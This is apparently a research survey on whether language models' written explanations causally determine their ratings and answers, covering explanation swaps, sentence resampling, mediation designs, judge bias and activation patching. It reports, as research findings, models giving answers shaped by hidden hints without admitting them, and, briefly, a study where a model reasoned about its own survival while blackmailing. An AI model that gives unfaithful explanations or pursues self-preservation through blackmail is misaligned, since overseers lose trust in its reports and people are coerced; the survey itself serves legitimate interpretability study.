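If the model's explanation is replaced with one about another drug, a change in the rating is hard to interpret. The borrowed explanation might say, "The rash cleared within a week. This is a manageable treatment." If the rating falls, this could be because the text is milder or because the report never mentions a rash. Comparing two borrowed explanations, neither of which fits the report, can help separate these causes. Suppose the mean rating is 4.1 after the model's own explanation, 3.8 after one borrowed from a drug it rated 4, and 3.4 after one borrowed from a drug it rated 2. The poor fit affects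 both borrowed explanations, so the 0.4-point difference between them is a better estimate of the content's influence than the 0.7-point difference between the model's own explanation and the one from the drug it rated 2.

*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) made comparisons of this kind in three diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It supplied each model with its own rationale, one from an opposite donor, or shuffled tokens. Switching from the model's own rationale to the opposite one shifted accuracy by 17.8 points in the direction the donor predicted. A coherent opposite rationale had an effect 28.3 points larger than the shuffled control, so the effect required readable text, not just certain words. Because these models can revise text in any order, the size of the effect is a poor guide for models that write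 the explanation first.

### Resampling single sentences

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly let the model write the replacement text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote to maths problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write something else. They compared the two distributions of final answers.

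When the model starts again just before a sentence, it may write the same thing in slightly different words, so Bogdan and colleagues keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs enough in meaning. Suppose the mean rating is 4.1 when an explanation keeps "This is a dangerous treatment". Of 100 fresh continuations, 60 replace it with an equivalent sentence and also average 4.1, while the other 40 say something different and average 3.6. The mean over all 100 is 3.9, so the sentence seems to raise the rating by only 0.2 points. Removing the 60 near-copies gives a better estimate of 0.5 points.

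Bogdan and colleagues first tried the older method of stopping the model after each sentence and forcing an answer, and found that sentences that carry out calculations had the most influence. When they used resampling, which lets the model continue normally, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more. A calculation often follows inevitably from the plan, so the model will carry it out anyway if someone deletes it. Forcing an answer misses this because the model has no chance to write the calculation again.

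Both measurements are useful for a rating, because the forced digit shows a sentence's immediate effect and the continuation also includes the effect of what the model writes next.

Macar and colleagues found that deleted ideas often return later in the text, so they resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out and counted the attempts. Statements about the model's own survival, which had only a small effect on blackmail, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Plans were harder to remove. Similarly, if an experimenter removed "dangerous" from an explanation about a drug, "alarming" could appear two sentences later. The explanation would still contain alarming language, so an unchanged rating would be weak evidence about the effect of that language.

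Their work on job applications also shows that a sentence can predict the answer without having much influence on it. When the reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. In a rating task, "Overall, the risk is high" could similarly predict a rating of 4 while having little effect on it.

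Macar and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 cases in which the model adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence produced the whole effect. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

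The influence of framing may be spread across the whole explanation, with no single decisive word to find. If a note in the drug report says that a senior doctor considers the treatment risky, the explanation may mention more injuries, omit the recoveries and use slightly darker language throughout. Each choice could move the rating by a few hundredths of a point, and a test of single keywords would probably miss changes that small.

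### When the rating moves and when it doesn't

Papers differ in how much they conclude from a changed answer, so these tests are not a simple check of whether explanations are real. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which injects hints into models' reasoning, says that a changed answer supports a causal role for the reasoning, while an unchanged answer means the reasoning may be decorative. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) concludes from a changed answer only that the model is not ignoring the text.

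A changed rating shows that the model uses its context, but not that its original explanation, which agreed with the report, produced the original rating. A sentence saying that sixty patients were injured would probably change the rating wherever it appeared in the context. Even reasoning written by a different model can help a model reach an answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies such transfers and explicitly declines to treat the borrowed reasoning as a faithful account of the model that uses it.

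An unchanged rating is just as ambiguous, because the model can still base it on the report. Suppose a model bases its rating on whichever is more alarming, the report or the explanation, and both suggest a 4. If the experimenter softens the explanation until it suggests a 2, the rating stays at 4 because of the report. If the experimenter hardens it until it suggests a 5, the rating rises to 5. The model follows the same rule both times, but the explanation would seem to have no effect if the experimenter ran only the first test, and to determine the rating if they ran only the second.

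Tests that replace whole explanations therefore need edits in both directions, as keyword tests do. Another check is to remove the report. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how reasoning helps models count items in long texts, removes either the prompt or the written reasoning just before the final answer. Doing the same in the drug example would show whether the explanation alone is enough to produce a rating of 4, and whether the report alone is. If each is enough, editing only one may not change the rating.

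## Separating the path through the explanation from the path around it

The wording of a trial report can affect both the explanation and the rating. One version might state that 194 of 200 patients had no liver injury, and another that six of the 200 did. Suppose the model writes a more alarming explanation for the second version and also rates the risk higher. The report's wording may have raised the rating directly, through the more alarming words in the explanation, or both. To measure each path, the experimenter has to vary the report and the explanation separately.

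### Four combinations of report and explanation

Call the version with 194 unharmed patients the gain report and the version with six injured ones the loss report. The model explains each report, and the experimenter then forces each explanation after each report and reads the expected rating. Here are some invented results:

| | Explanation written for the gain report | Explanation written for the loss report |
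|---|---|---|
| Gain report | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Loss report | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Write Y(report, explanation) for the mean rating in a cell. The total effect compares the two cells in which the explanation belongs to its report:

total = Y(loss, loss) − Y(gain, gain) = 3.4 − 2.6 = 0.8

The direct effect changes the report and keeps the gain explanation:

direct = Y(loss, gain) − Y(gain, gain) = 3.0 − 2.6 = 0.4

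The indirect effect keeps the gain report and changes the explanation:

indirect = Y(gain, loss) − Y(gain, gain) = 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3

These add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.1 is an interaction. The loss explanation raises the rating by 0.4 after the loss report but by only 0.3 after the gain report, perhaps because worried words affect the rating more when the report also sounds worrying.

The split between direct and indirect effects depends on the starting point. Measured from the loss report and its explanation, the direct effect is 3.4 − 2.9 = 0.5 and the indirect effect is 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4. The share of the total effect that passes through the explanation is therefore 50% from this starting point, compared with 38% from the other. Readers can calculate both shares if all four mean ratings are published.

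Each cell should average over many explanations, since the model could have written others. For the gain report with loss explanations, the mean is

Y(gain, loss) = Σ P(e | loss report) × E[rating | gain report, do(e)]

With 20 explanations sampled for each report, the experimenter forces all 40 after both reports and gets 80 expected ratings, 20 per cell.

Running all four cells is useful even if the total effect is zero. The loss report might raise the rating by 0.4 directly but also lead the model to write calmer explanations that lower it by 0.4. A comparison of ordinary responses would then show no effect of the wording, even though the wording affected the rating through both paths.

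The direct effect includes every influence that bypasses the visible explanation. If the model writes new hidden reasoning before the forced text, that reasoning's influence counts as direct. Forcing the text may also change such a model's ratings, so the experimenter should collect responses to both reports without forced text and check that the mean ratings are close to 2.6 and 3.4.

Of the three confounders (the input, hidden reasoning and the explanation's other wording), only the last is still part of the indirect effect. The loss explanations may mention different facts as well as use darker words. The experimenter can isolate the framing keywords by replacing them with neutral words in the loss explanations and forcing the edited texts after the gain report. If the mean falls from 2.9 to 2.8, the keywords account for 0.1 of the indirect effect of 0.3, and an eighth of the total effect.

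Explanations that state the rating ("I would call this a 3") need separate treatment. If the experimenter leaves such sentences in, the indirect effect will partly measure whether the model copies the stated number.

### When the transplanted text does not fit

An explanation written for one input can be wrong about another. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) studied questions with a correct answer and used three of the four combinations of question and reasoning. It altered each question and had a model write reasoning for both versions, but left out the altered question with its own reasoning. One original question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered question replaced Vulcan with Neptune. The reasoning for the altered question was that Poseidon and Neptune have similar roles, both being gods of the sea. That reasoning is irrelevant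 if the experimenter puts it after the question about Vulcan. A model that disregards it and answers "no" is responding correctly, but the experiment would record a small indirect effect.

The gain and loss reports largely avoid this problem because they state the same facts. "Six patients developed liver injury" is true after either one. The risky sentences are those that contain mistakes or describe the report's wording, such as "The report stresses that most patients were unharmed". Before transplanting an explanation, someone should check it against the other report and flag any sentence that is false of that report or refers to something it doesn't contain. The flagged explanations could be the ones that the report's wording influenced most, so the experimenter should give the results with and without them.

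A poor fit between report and explanation can change the split between the paths without changing the total. Suppose the model gives less weight to any explanation that doesn't match its report. The gain report with the loss explanation might then get 2.7 instead of 2.9, and the loss report with the gain explanation 3.3 instead of 3.0. The direct effect becomes 0.7, the indirect effect 0.1 and the interaction zero. The total is still 0.8, so it doesn't reveal that the experiment has understated the influence of the explanation.

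If a mismatch instead makes the model more cautious, it might raise the ratings in both mixed cells by 0.2. The direct effect would then be 0.6, the indirect effect 0.5 and the interaction −0.3. A large negative interaction is therefore a good reason to reread the transplanted texts.

### What crossed experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have applied this design to a numerical rating and two framings of the same facts. The closest one uses hints. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small open models reasoning questions with and without a hint towards an answer the model had not chosen. The hint was a line saying that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, a metadata tag containing it, or black squares marking it. With p(input, text) as the probability of the hinted answer, their effects are

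direct = p(hint, text written without it) − p(no hint, text written without it)

indirect = p(no hint, text written with it) − p(no hint, text written without it)

Their analysis concerns texts that do not mention the hint. This also helps the transplanted texts fit the new prompt, which does not include the professor. But the language model that screened the texts found only 31% of the mentions, so some texts that refer to the hint probably remained.

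With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions. For Gemma 3 4B, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on two of the three sets, while for Llama 3 8B the indirect effect was larger on two. The metadata tag influenced the answer mostly directly, and the black squares mostly through the text. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the tag reveals the answer, so the model writes reasoning to fit it, whereas the squares are subtler, so the answer depends more on the reasoning.

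For Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata tag was negative on both sets tested, meaning that the text the model wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. A total effect can hide this kind of opposition between the path through the text and the path around it.

Their two formulas leave out the fourth combination, the hint paired with the text the model wrote when given that hint, so they do not give the interaction. Some texts also state an answer before the final prompt asks for one, so part of the indirect effect may come from the model repeating that answer. A rating experiment can avoid this by removing any stated number from the text.

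Macar and colleagues also measured an indirect effect when they transplanted hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint. They used only questions on which the hint had raised the hinted answer's frequency by at least ten percentage points, so their effects are probably larger than those on an ordinary set of questions.

Paul and colleagues measured both effects as accuracy lost, in percentage points. In the table, the indirect effect comes from changing the reasoning, and the direct effect comes from changing the question.

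| Model | Effect | Yes-or-no questions | School word problems | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Indirect | 15.3 | 56.3 | 21.1 |
| ChatGPT | Direct | 9.1 | 1.0 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 | Indirect | 40.0 | 21.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 22.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT relied almost entirely on the written reasoning for word problems, while GPT-4 relied more on the question. These are old models, and mismatches between the texts and the questions may have distorted the figures. Still, both studies suggest that a rating will depend on both paths, in proportions that change with the model and the task. A split such as "38% through the explanation" would need retesting for each new use.

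### A benchmark that asks for the number first

Gain and loss wording changes ratings. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, covering health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, somebody considers putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that there won't be one. Each scenario has a gain, a loss and a neutral version at each of four probabilities, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

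Seven models answered each prompt with a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), three ratings from 1 to 5 and a short explanation. The ratings covered risk, confidence, and actionability, which is how strongly the response supports a concrete course of action. Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.285 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.259 to 0.311. Every model showed an increase, from 0.069 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.729 for GPT-4o-mini. The average increase was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%.

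The text changed too. Three people read 140 pairs of responses and rated how risky the proposed action sounded, how directly the response guided the user, and how certain the response sounded. The last column gives the rank correlation between their ratings and the model's ratings.

| What people rated | Gain | Loss | Model's matching rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How risky the action sounded | 3.24 | 3.51 | Risk | .704 |
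| How directive the response was | 3.23 | 3.55 | Actionability | .307 |
| How certain it sounded | 3.36 | 3.44 | Confidence | .407 |

Loss wording made responses sound riskier by 0.27 points and raised the models' risk ratings by a similar amount. The riskier-sounding explanations are very unlikely to have raised the ratings, because the prompt requested the fields in the order recommendation, risk, actionability, confidence, explanation. If the models kept to this order, they wrote the explanation after all the numbers, so it cannot have caused any of them.

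Qwen3-VL-235B wrote a reasoning trace before its risk rating, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before they respond. But the largest shifts came from GPT-4o-mini (0.729) and GPT-4.1-mini (0.448), which do not reason first. Loss wording can evidently raise a rating substantially even when the model writes no explanation first.

The recommendation is a more likely influence, since it comes just before the risk rating. Loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, most often from "uncertain" to "no", while reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63%. A model that has just written "no" may rate the risk higher to match. Asking for the risk rating first would show how much of the 0.285 remains when the recommendation can't affect the rating.

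The correlation of .704 is weaker evidence of a link between text and number than it looks. The annotators did not see the model's ratings, its name or which framing it had received, but they did see the scenario and a neutral statement of the probability. A plan with a 20% chance of success probably sounds risky to people and gets a high risk rating from models, however the explanation is worded. Severity causes the same problem in the 100 drug reports. Correlating the changes from gain to loss within each pair would remove most of this problem, because both responses in a pair concern the same scenario and odds.

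Loss wording raised the models' numerical confidence ratings by 0.352 points across the benchmark. Annotators also rated the responses as sounding 0.08 points more certain, but this rise was not significant. The two figures come from samples of very different sizes, and the annotators agreed only moderately about certainty, which makes a real shift harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the framing effect in three of the models, using 32 scenarios. Stating both probabilities in one sentence reduced the risk shift from 0.363 to −0.010. This was almost certain to happen, because the gain and loss versions of a scenario then become the same prompt. Telling the models to look past the wording, a more demanding test, reduced the shift to 0.154. Both methods change the prompt, before the model writes anything, so they could not have separated the two paths even if the explanation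 had come first.

The benchmark would suit a crossed experiment well because both prompts in each pair describe the same facts. An experimenter could move the explanation to the top of the JSON object, collect explanations for both prompts, and then force the model to continue from each explanation under each prompt. The recommendation would have to stay after the risk rating, or its effect on the rating would mix with the explanation's.

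### A rating that moved while the labels seemed not to

In Szeider's impossible data-submission task, the ratings seem to change without a matching change in the words. Strain ratings fell by 1.17 points on the 7-point scale after a model used the soothing reset tool, while labels such as "frustrated" shifted only slightly and not significantly (p = .46). None of the 200 runs completed the task, so the fall did not reflect progress.

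The rating fell by 1.38 to 1.52 points in three models. It fell by only 0.38 in GPT-5.1, whose average rating was 2.08 before using the tool and so had little room to drop. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller falls in all four models.

To find out which words mattered, Szeider varied the tool's description and the message it returned. When he paired the soothing description with a plainer message, ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so he concludes that the description is the main cause. But the plainer message still included the claim that the model's processing state had been reset. The description was also in the context before the model used the tool, so using the tool or reading the returned message must have contributed to the drop.

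The steadiness of the labels doesn't show that the words and the number are separate outputs, partly because the analysis sorted free text into three classes. Words such as "calm" and "hopeful" counted as positive, words such as "frustrated" and "stuck" as negative, and everything else as neutral. More than half the labels were neutral both before and after. If a model goes from "persistent" with a 5 to "focused" with a 3, its wording and rating have both become milder, but its label is still neutral.

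The statistical tests also differ. Szeider analyzed the ratings with a model that compares calls within the same run, but used a chi-square test for the labels. The published chi-square value is about what one would get by treating the 283 labels before the tool and the 283 after it as unrelated. That ignores the pairing, which would have helped to detect a change. The labels did move in the expected direction, as the share of positive labels rose by 4.9 points and the share of negative ones fell by 1.6.

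A fairer comparison would put both outputs on the same scale. People who see only the labels, in random order, could rate the strain each one expresses from 1 to 7. If their ratings fell by 1.0 while the models' own fell by 1.17, the words and the numbers would have changed by similar amounts. If people's ratings fell by 0.1, with a narrow interval, that would be good evidence that the tool affected the number more than the words.

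Even such a clear difference would leave the coupling between label and rating unknown. The tool instructions list the label before the rating, so the label was probably in the context when the model wrote the number. To measure the label's effect, an experimenter could force the label "frustrated" or "calm determination" both before and after the model uses the tool, then compare the ratings across the four combinations. Short labels suit this design because they rarely contradict the conversation. The experiment would need an open model, but all four models Szeider used are proprietary.

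Szeider offers two readings of the falling ratings. The first is that nothing changed inside the model and it merely wrote what fits a story about relief, so its report is unfaithful. The second is that the tool's description changed how the model was processing the task, and the report faithfully describes that change. He compares the second reading to a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill, whose report we don't call false.

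He tested a simpler explanation, that models report relief because the description implies they should. He added an instruction to rate only their progress on the task and ignore language implying relief. Ratings still fell after Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used the tool, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using it. This is evidence against simple compliance, but behaviour alone cannot rule out either reading. On both readings, the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

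Whether the label and the rating are coupled is also a separate question from whether the model's state changed. A model whose state changed might produce the label and the rating independently from that state, while a model whose state did not change might write "calm determination" to fit the story and then give a 3 to fit the label.

### Judges that see misleading labels

Tapwal and colleagues vary the source labels on two summaries and measure the judge's verdict and its explanation separately. The labels are correct, swapped, uninformative or missing. In another condition, the judge sees swapped labels, gives a verdict, then learns the correct labels and may revise its verdict. In most experiments, both summaries are paraphrases from the same language model, so neither should win. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

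For verdicts, the main measure is the share of movement, relative to the condition without labels, that goes towards the summary the label favours. This share can be misleading by itself because it equals 1 even if only 1% of verdicts move, provided they all move towards that summary. Tapwal and colleagues therefore also report the size of the shift.

For explanations, they keep only the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same, then ask how much the text changed and whether it moved towards the label. The change in the text is

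drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

where cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the two explanations. The idea is sound, but the reported values are hard to interpret. A drift of 0.75 to 0.81 implies a similarity of −0.50 to −0.62, which would be strange for two accounts of the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the researchers also define.

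The measure of movement towards the label scores an explanation 1 if it is closer to a description of the favoured label and 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label. Mistral 7B had the highest value, about 0.43, so fewer than half of its explanations were closer to the favoured label. Without the same score for explanations written with no labels, we can't tell whether the labels raised the value.

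The verdicts give clearer evidence. In the basic protocol, Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 comparisons without labels and in all 1,000 with correct labels. The explanation cannot have caused this shift, since the template puts the verdict first.

The results for swapped labels are confusing. Gemma still chose summary 1 in 800 cases, and Mistral and Zephyr did so in all 1,000. If the judges had followed the labels, swapping them should have reversed the preference. The main text reports negligible anchoring, but the appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring on misleading labels. The appendix also says the candidates' identities stayed fixed in this condition, so it is unclear what the judges saw. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which tests judges for influences they do not acknowledge, uses a safer design. It shows every pair with the labels both ways round and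 keeps the labels' wording and punctuation the same.

### Writing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues also test a remedy, Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, and may not change the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict. They compare this with the basic protocol and with one that lists the same criteria but still has the verdict before the explanation in its output template. These are Gemma's verdicts:

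| Protocol | Labels | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 540 | 460 | 0 |
| Basic | Correct | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria listed | None | 97 | 63 | 840 |
| Criteria listed | Correct | 680 | 105 | 215 |
| Evidence first | None | 34 | 29 | 937 |
| Evidence first | Correct | 39 | 36 | 925 |

Listing the criteria helped Gemma recognise ties, but only until it saw the labels. With evidence first, the labels made almost no difference. The other four judges showed the same pattern. When judges learned the correct labels after seeing swapped ones, they revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts in the basic protocol and 5% to 22% with evidence first.

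The evidence-first judge's ties match what people said about the pairs, and its few other verdicts did not lean towards the label. But a judge that always declared a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it would be useless, so we need a test on pairs with a clear winner. Tapwal and colleagues did compare language-model summaries with much weaker ones made by older methods, but they don't name the protocol they used, so we can't tell whether the evidence-first judge still picks the better summary. All five judges are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results have no confidence intervals.

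The remedy is meant to make the labels affect the score only through the written evidence. It does not fully close the direct path, because the labels are still in the judging prompt and the judge is merely instructed to score from the notes. The labels can also affect the notes, for instance by changing which passages the judge quotes. Scoring in a separate call that contains the notes but no labels would close the direct path. Comparing the scores for notes written under different labels would then measure the indirect effect.

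The same arrangement could work for the drug. The model would first quote the report's statements about the six injured patients and the two who needed hospital care, and a separate call would rate the risk from those quotations alone. The word "dangerous" could then affect the rating only if it appeared in the report itself.

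## Looking inside the model for the link

Editing an explanation shows how much the wording changes the rating, but not how it does so inside the model. "Manageable" might lower the drug's rating directly, because the model uses that word when it computes the digit, or indirectly, by changing the activations at later tokens. If the rating doesn't change, the model may have formed a firm internal estimate of 4 before it wrote anything. If a model's weights are open, researchers can examine these possibilities by recording and changing its activations.

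Nearly all current language models are transformers, which hold a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and update it layer by layer. Within a layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a component called an MLP processes each token's list separately. The model computes the digit's probabilities from the top-layer activations at the token just before it, the colon in "Risk:". "Dangerous" can therefore affect the rating only if attention carries information from that word to the colon, either directly or through the tokens in between.

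No published study appears to have looked inside a model to see whether a framing word in its explanation affects its rating. Researchers have instead traced hints, answers and judgements of quality, and the drug examples below adapt their methods.

### Predicting the rating before the explanation

A probe is a simple predictor that takes activations as input. To test whether a rating can be predicted before the model writes its explanation, an experimenter runs the model on several hundred drug reports and saves the activations at the last token of each prompt. The model then writes its explanations and ratings. The experimenter fits the probe to half the reports and checks how well it predicts the final ratings for the other half.

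Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four kinds of two-choice question. Their probe is a direction in the space of activations:

w = mean activations before "yes" answers − mean activations before "no" answers

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the activations for a new question point along w. The table gives the AUC of the best probe in each model and the average gain in accuracy from writing out the reasoning.

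| Task | AUC, lowest to highest model | Mean gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy, presumably because the models could answer those questions without it.

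Another experiment in the same study shows that reasoning can influence an answer even when the answer was predictable beforehand. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronisms with a version that pointed to the wrong answer, more than half the answers flipped in every model. The models could mostly do without their reasoning, though, since replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

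A probe can predict a model's ratings from its initial leaning even if the words in its explanation fully determine those ratings, as a made-up case shows. Before explaining anything, a model leans towards a high rating on 50 drug reports and a low one on another 50. It writes "dangerous" in 48 of the high-leaning cases and "manageable" in the other two, and does the reverse for the low-leaning cases. It gives a 4 after every "dangerous" and a 2 after every "manageable". A probe that detects the lean perfectly will correctly predict 96 of the 100 ratings, because the lean predicts the word in those cases.

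A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt cannot predict how the rating will differ between explanations of the same report. If a model without hidden reasoning explains one report 20 times, those activations are the same every time, so any difference in the expected rating after the explanations must come from the explanations themselves. An experimenter can therefore compare how much the expected rating varies between reports with how much it varies between explanations of one report. A probe may predict ratings well across reports even when the text accounts for all the variation within each report.

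Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction w affects the answer by using steering, which here meant adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped more answers than adding an equally long vector at right angles to w. In some flipped responses, the model wrote a false premise that supported the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In others, it wrote true premises and then gave an answer that did not follow from them, which suggests that w can affect the answer without changing the written reasoning.

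But the steering continued while the model gave its answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier estimate. For a rating, the experimenter could steer only at the end of the prompt and force the same explanation with and without steering. Any remaining shift in the rating would not be due to a change in the explanation's words.

### Early answers in reasoning models

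In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Ordinary linear probes performed close to chance, but a probe that learned which tokens to weight most succeeded, probably because the relevant information is not at a fixed place in a long text. When a probe fails, the experimenter may therefore just have chosen the wrong type of probe.

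How early the answer became predictable depended on the questions. On a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe was accurate from the start of the reasoning, while another language model that read the reasoning could not identify the answer until much later. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the language model reading the reasoning improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

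Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Because the researchers removed the later text, this is better evidence that the text contributed little than the probe's accuracy alone. A drug rating is probably predictable early too, but that wouldn't show what an opposite framing word would do to the rating.

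### Blocking attention to the keyword

An experimenter can test whether the rating depends on information from "dangerous" by stopping the colon in "Risk:" from attending to that word. Attention gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The experimenter sets the weight on "dangerous" to zero in a band of layers and scales up the other weights so that they still add up to one. This cuts the direct link without changing any text.

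Cutting any link disturbs the model a little, so the experimenter should also block another word for comparison. That word should have the same number of tokens as the keyword, be about as far from the colon, and normally receive a similar weight.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example with a self-reported number. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then stated its confidence from 0 to 9, without written reasoning. A line break followed the answer, and a colon came just before the confidence digit. The researchers blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows how often this changed the digit at the most sensitive layers.

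| Blocked link | Digits changed | Most sensitive layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the line break after the answer | About 21% | 30–36 |
| From the colon to the token after that line break (control) | About 10% | No clear effect |
| From the colon to the question and answer | About 10% | No clear effect |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The last two rows suggest that information moved from the answer to the line break, and some layers later from the line break to the colon, rather than directly from the question and answer to the colon. The line break came before any request for a confidence rating, so the model had apparently begun to evaluate its answer without being asked to. Blocking the main link had a modest effect. It changed the digit about 11 percentage points more often than the control did, but most digits stayed the same, so the information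 probably also travels by other paths.

When a longer prompt put more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the confidence rating, blocking the colon's link to the line break changed no more ratings than the control did. Kumaran and colleagues think the tokens in between relayed the information. This is a serious problem for a keyword test, because "Treatment", the full stop and "Risk" all come between "dangerous" and the digit, and any of them could relay the alarming judgement. Armstrong's one-token study also found such relays, starting at different depths in different model families.

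The experimenter should therefore also stop every later token from attending to the keyword. Imagine that the drug's expected rating is 4.10 and that blocking gives these results:

| Which tokens can no longer attend to the word | "Dangerous" blocked | Control word blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the colon | 4.05 | 4.06 |
| Every later token | 3.85 | 4.02 |

Blocking only the colon seems to have almost no effect, 0.01 points beyond the control. Blocking every later token lowers the rating by 0.17 points more than the control, so most of the word's influence must pass through the tokens between it and the colon.

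### Patching in the opposite word

Blocking compares "dangerous" with a gap in the text. Activation patching compares it with "manageable". The experimenter forces two explanations that differ only in this word and have the same number of tokens. In the run with "manageable", called the source, they save the activations at that word in one layer. They then repeat the run with "dangerous", called the baseline, and overwrite the activations at the same word and layer with the saved ones. The effect as a share of the whole difference between the two words is

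normalised effect = (patched − baseline) / (source − baseline)

In the opening example, the expected rating is 4.1 after "dangerous" and 3.7 after "manageable". If the patched run gives 3.8, the normalised effect is (3.8 − 4.1) / (3.7 − 4.1) = 0.75, which means the patch produces three-quarters of the change that swapping the word would.

The value must be 1 for a patch before the first layer, which is the same as typing "manageable", and 0 for a patch after the last layer, because no later token can then draw on the keyword. A high value in an early layer therefore adds nothing to what the keyword edit already showed. It is more useful to see where the value falls. If it is 0.75 in layer 10 and 0.10 in layer 20, other tokens have picked up most of the word's influence by layer 20, and patching "treatment" or the full stop there may show which ones.

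The formula becomes unreliable when the two words give nearly the same rating. If the source and baseline ratings differ by only 0.02 points, a random change of 0.01 looks like half the effect. The experimenter should report the shift in scale points alongside the ratio, and omit the ratio when the keyword edit has no clear effect.

Patching can also test whether an internal estimate affects the rating without going through the words. Kumaran and colleagues moved activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it, and both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with equal confidence. For the drug, one could take activations from the end of a prompt about a mild case, patch them into the prompt about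 the six liver injuries, and force the same explanation in both runs. A lower rating would show that the patched activations influence the rating independently of the visible explanation.

### What an intervention has to beat

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In the confidence study, probes could predict stated confidence from the token after the line break, but steering and patching that token had no effect. Interventions can also mislead, because inserting foreign activations may change the output regardless of what information they carry.

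*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for both problems. An intervention should outperform a matched one that lacks the content of the variable under test. The two should act at the same place in the model, use the same fitting procedure and, as far as possible, make edits of the same size, and the experimenter should report any mismatch.

Eftekharizadeh tested ordinary evidence by adding to multiple-choice questions a line in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. With this line, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, they credited the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. The experiments tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's opinion.

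Patching activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the output measure by 0.194. In the control, patching in activations from a question where the expert endorsed a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. The movement therefore came almost entirely from inserting activations from another run rather than from what the expert had endorsed, so it is weak evidence of a link.

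A more refined test used directions fitted to represent which option the expert endorsed. In Llama 3.2 3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation in new questions. Erasing them had a small but reliable effect, 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the expert's choice. This was clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction drawn to resemble the model's usual activations, so the result would have counted as a success if that had been the only control. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The test therefore failed under the rule Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%.

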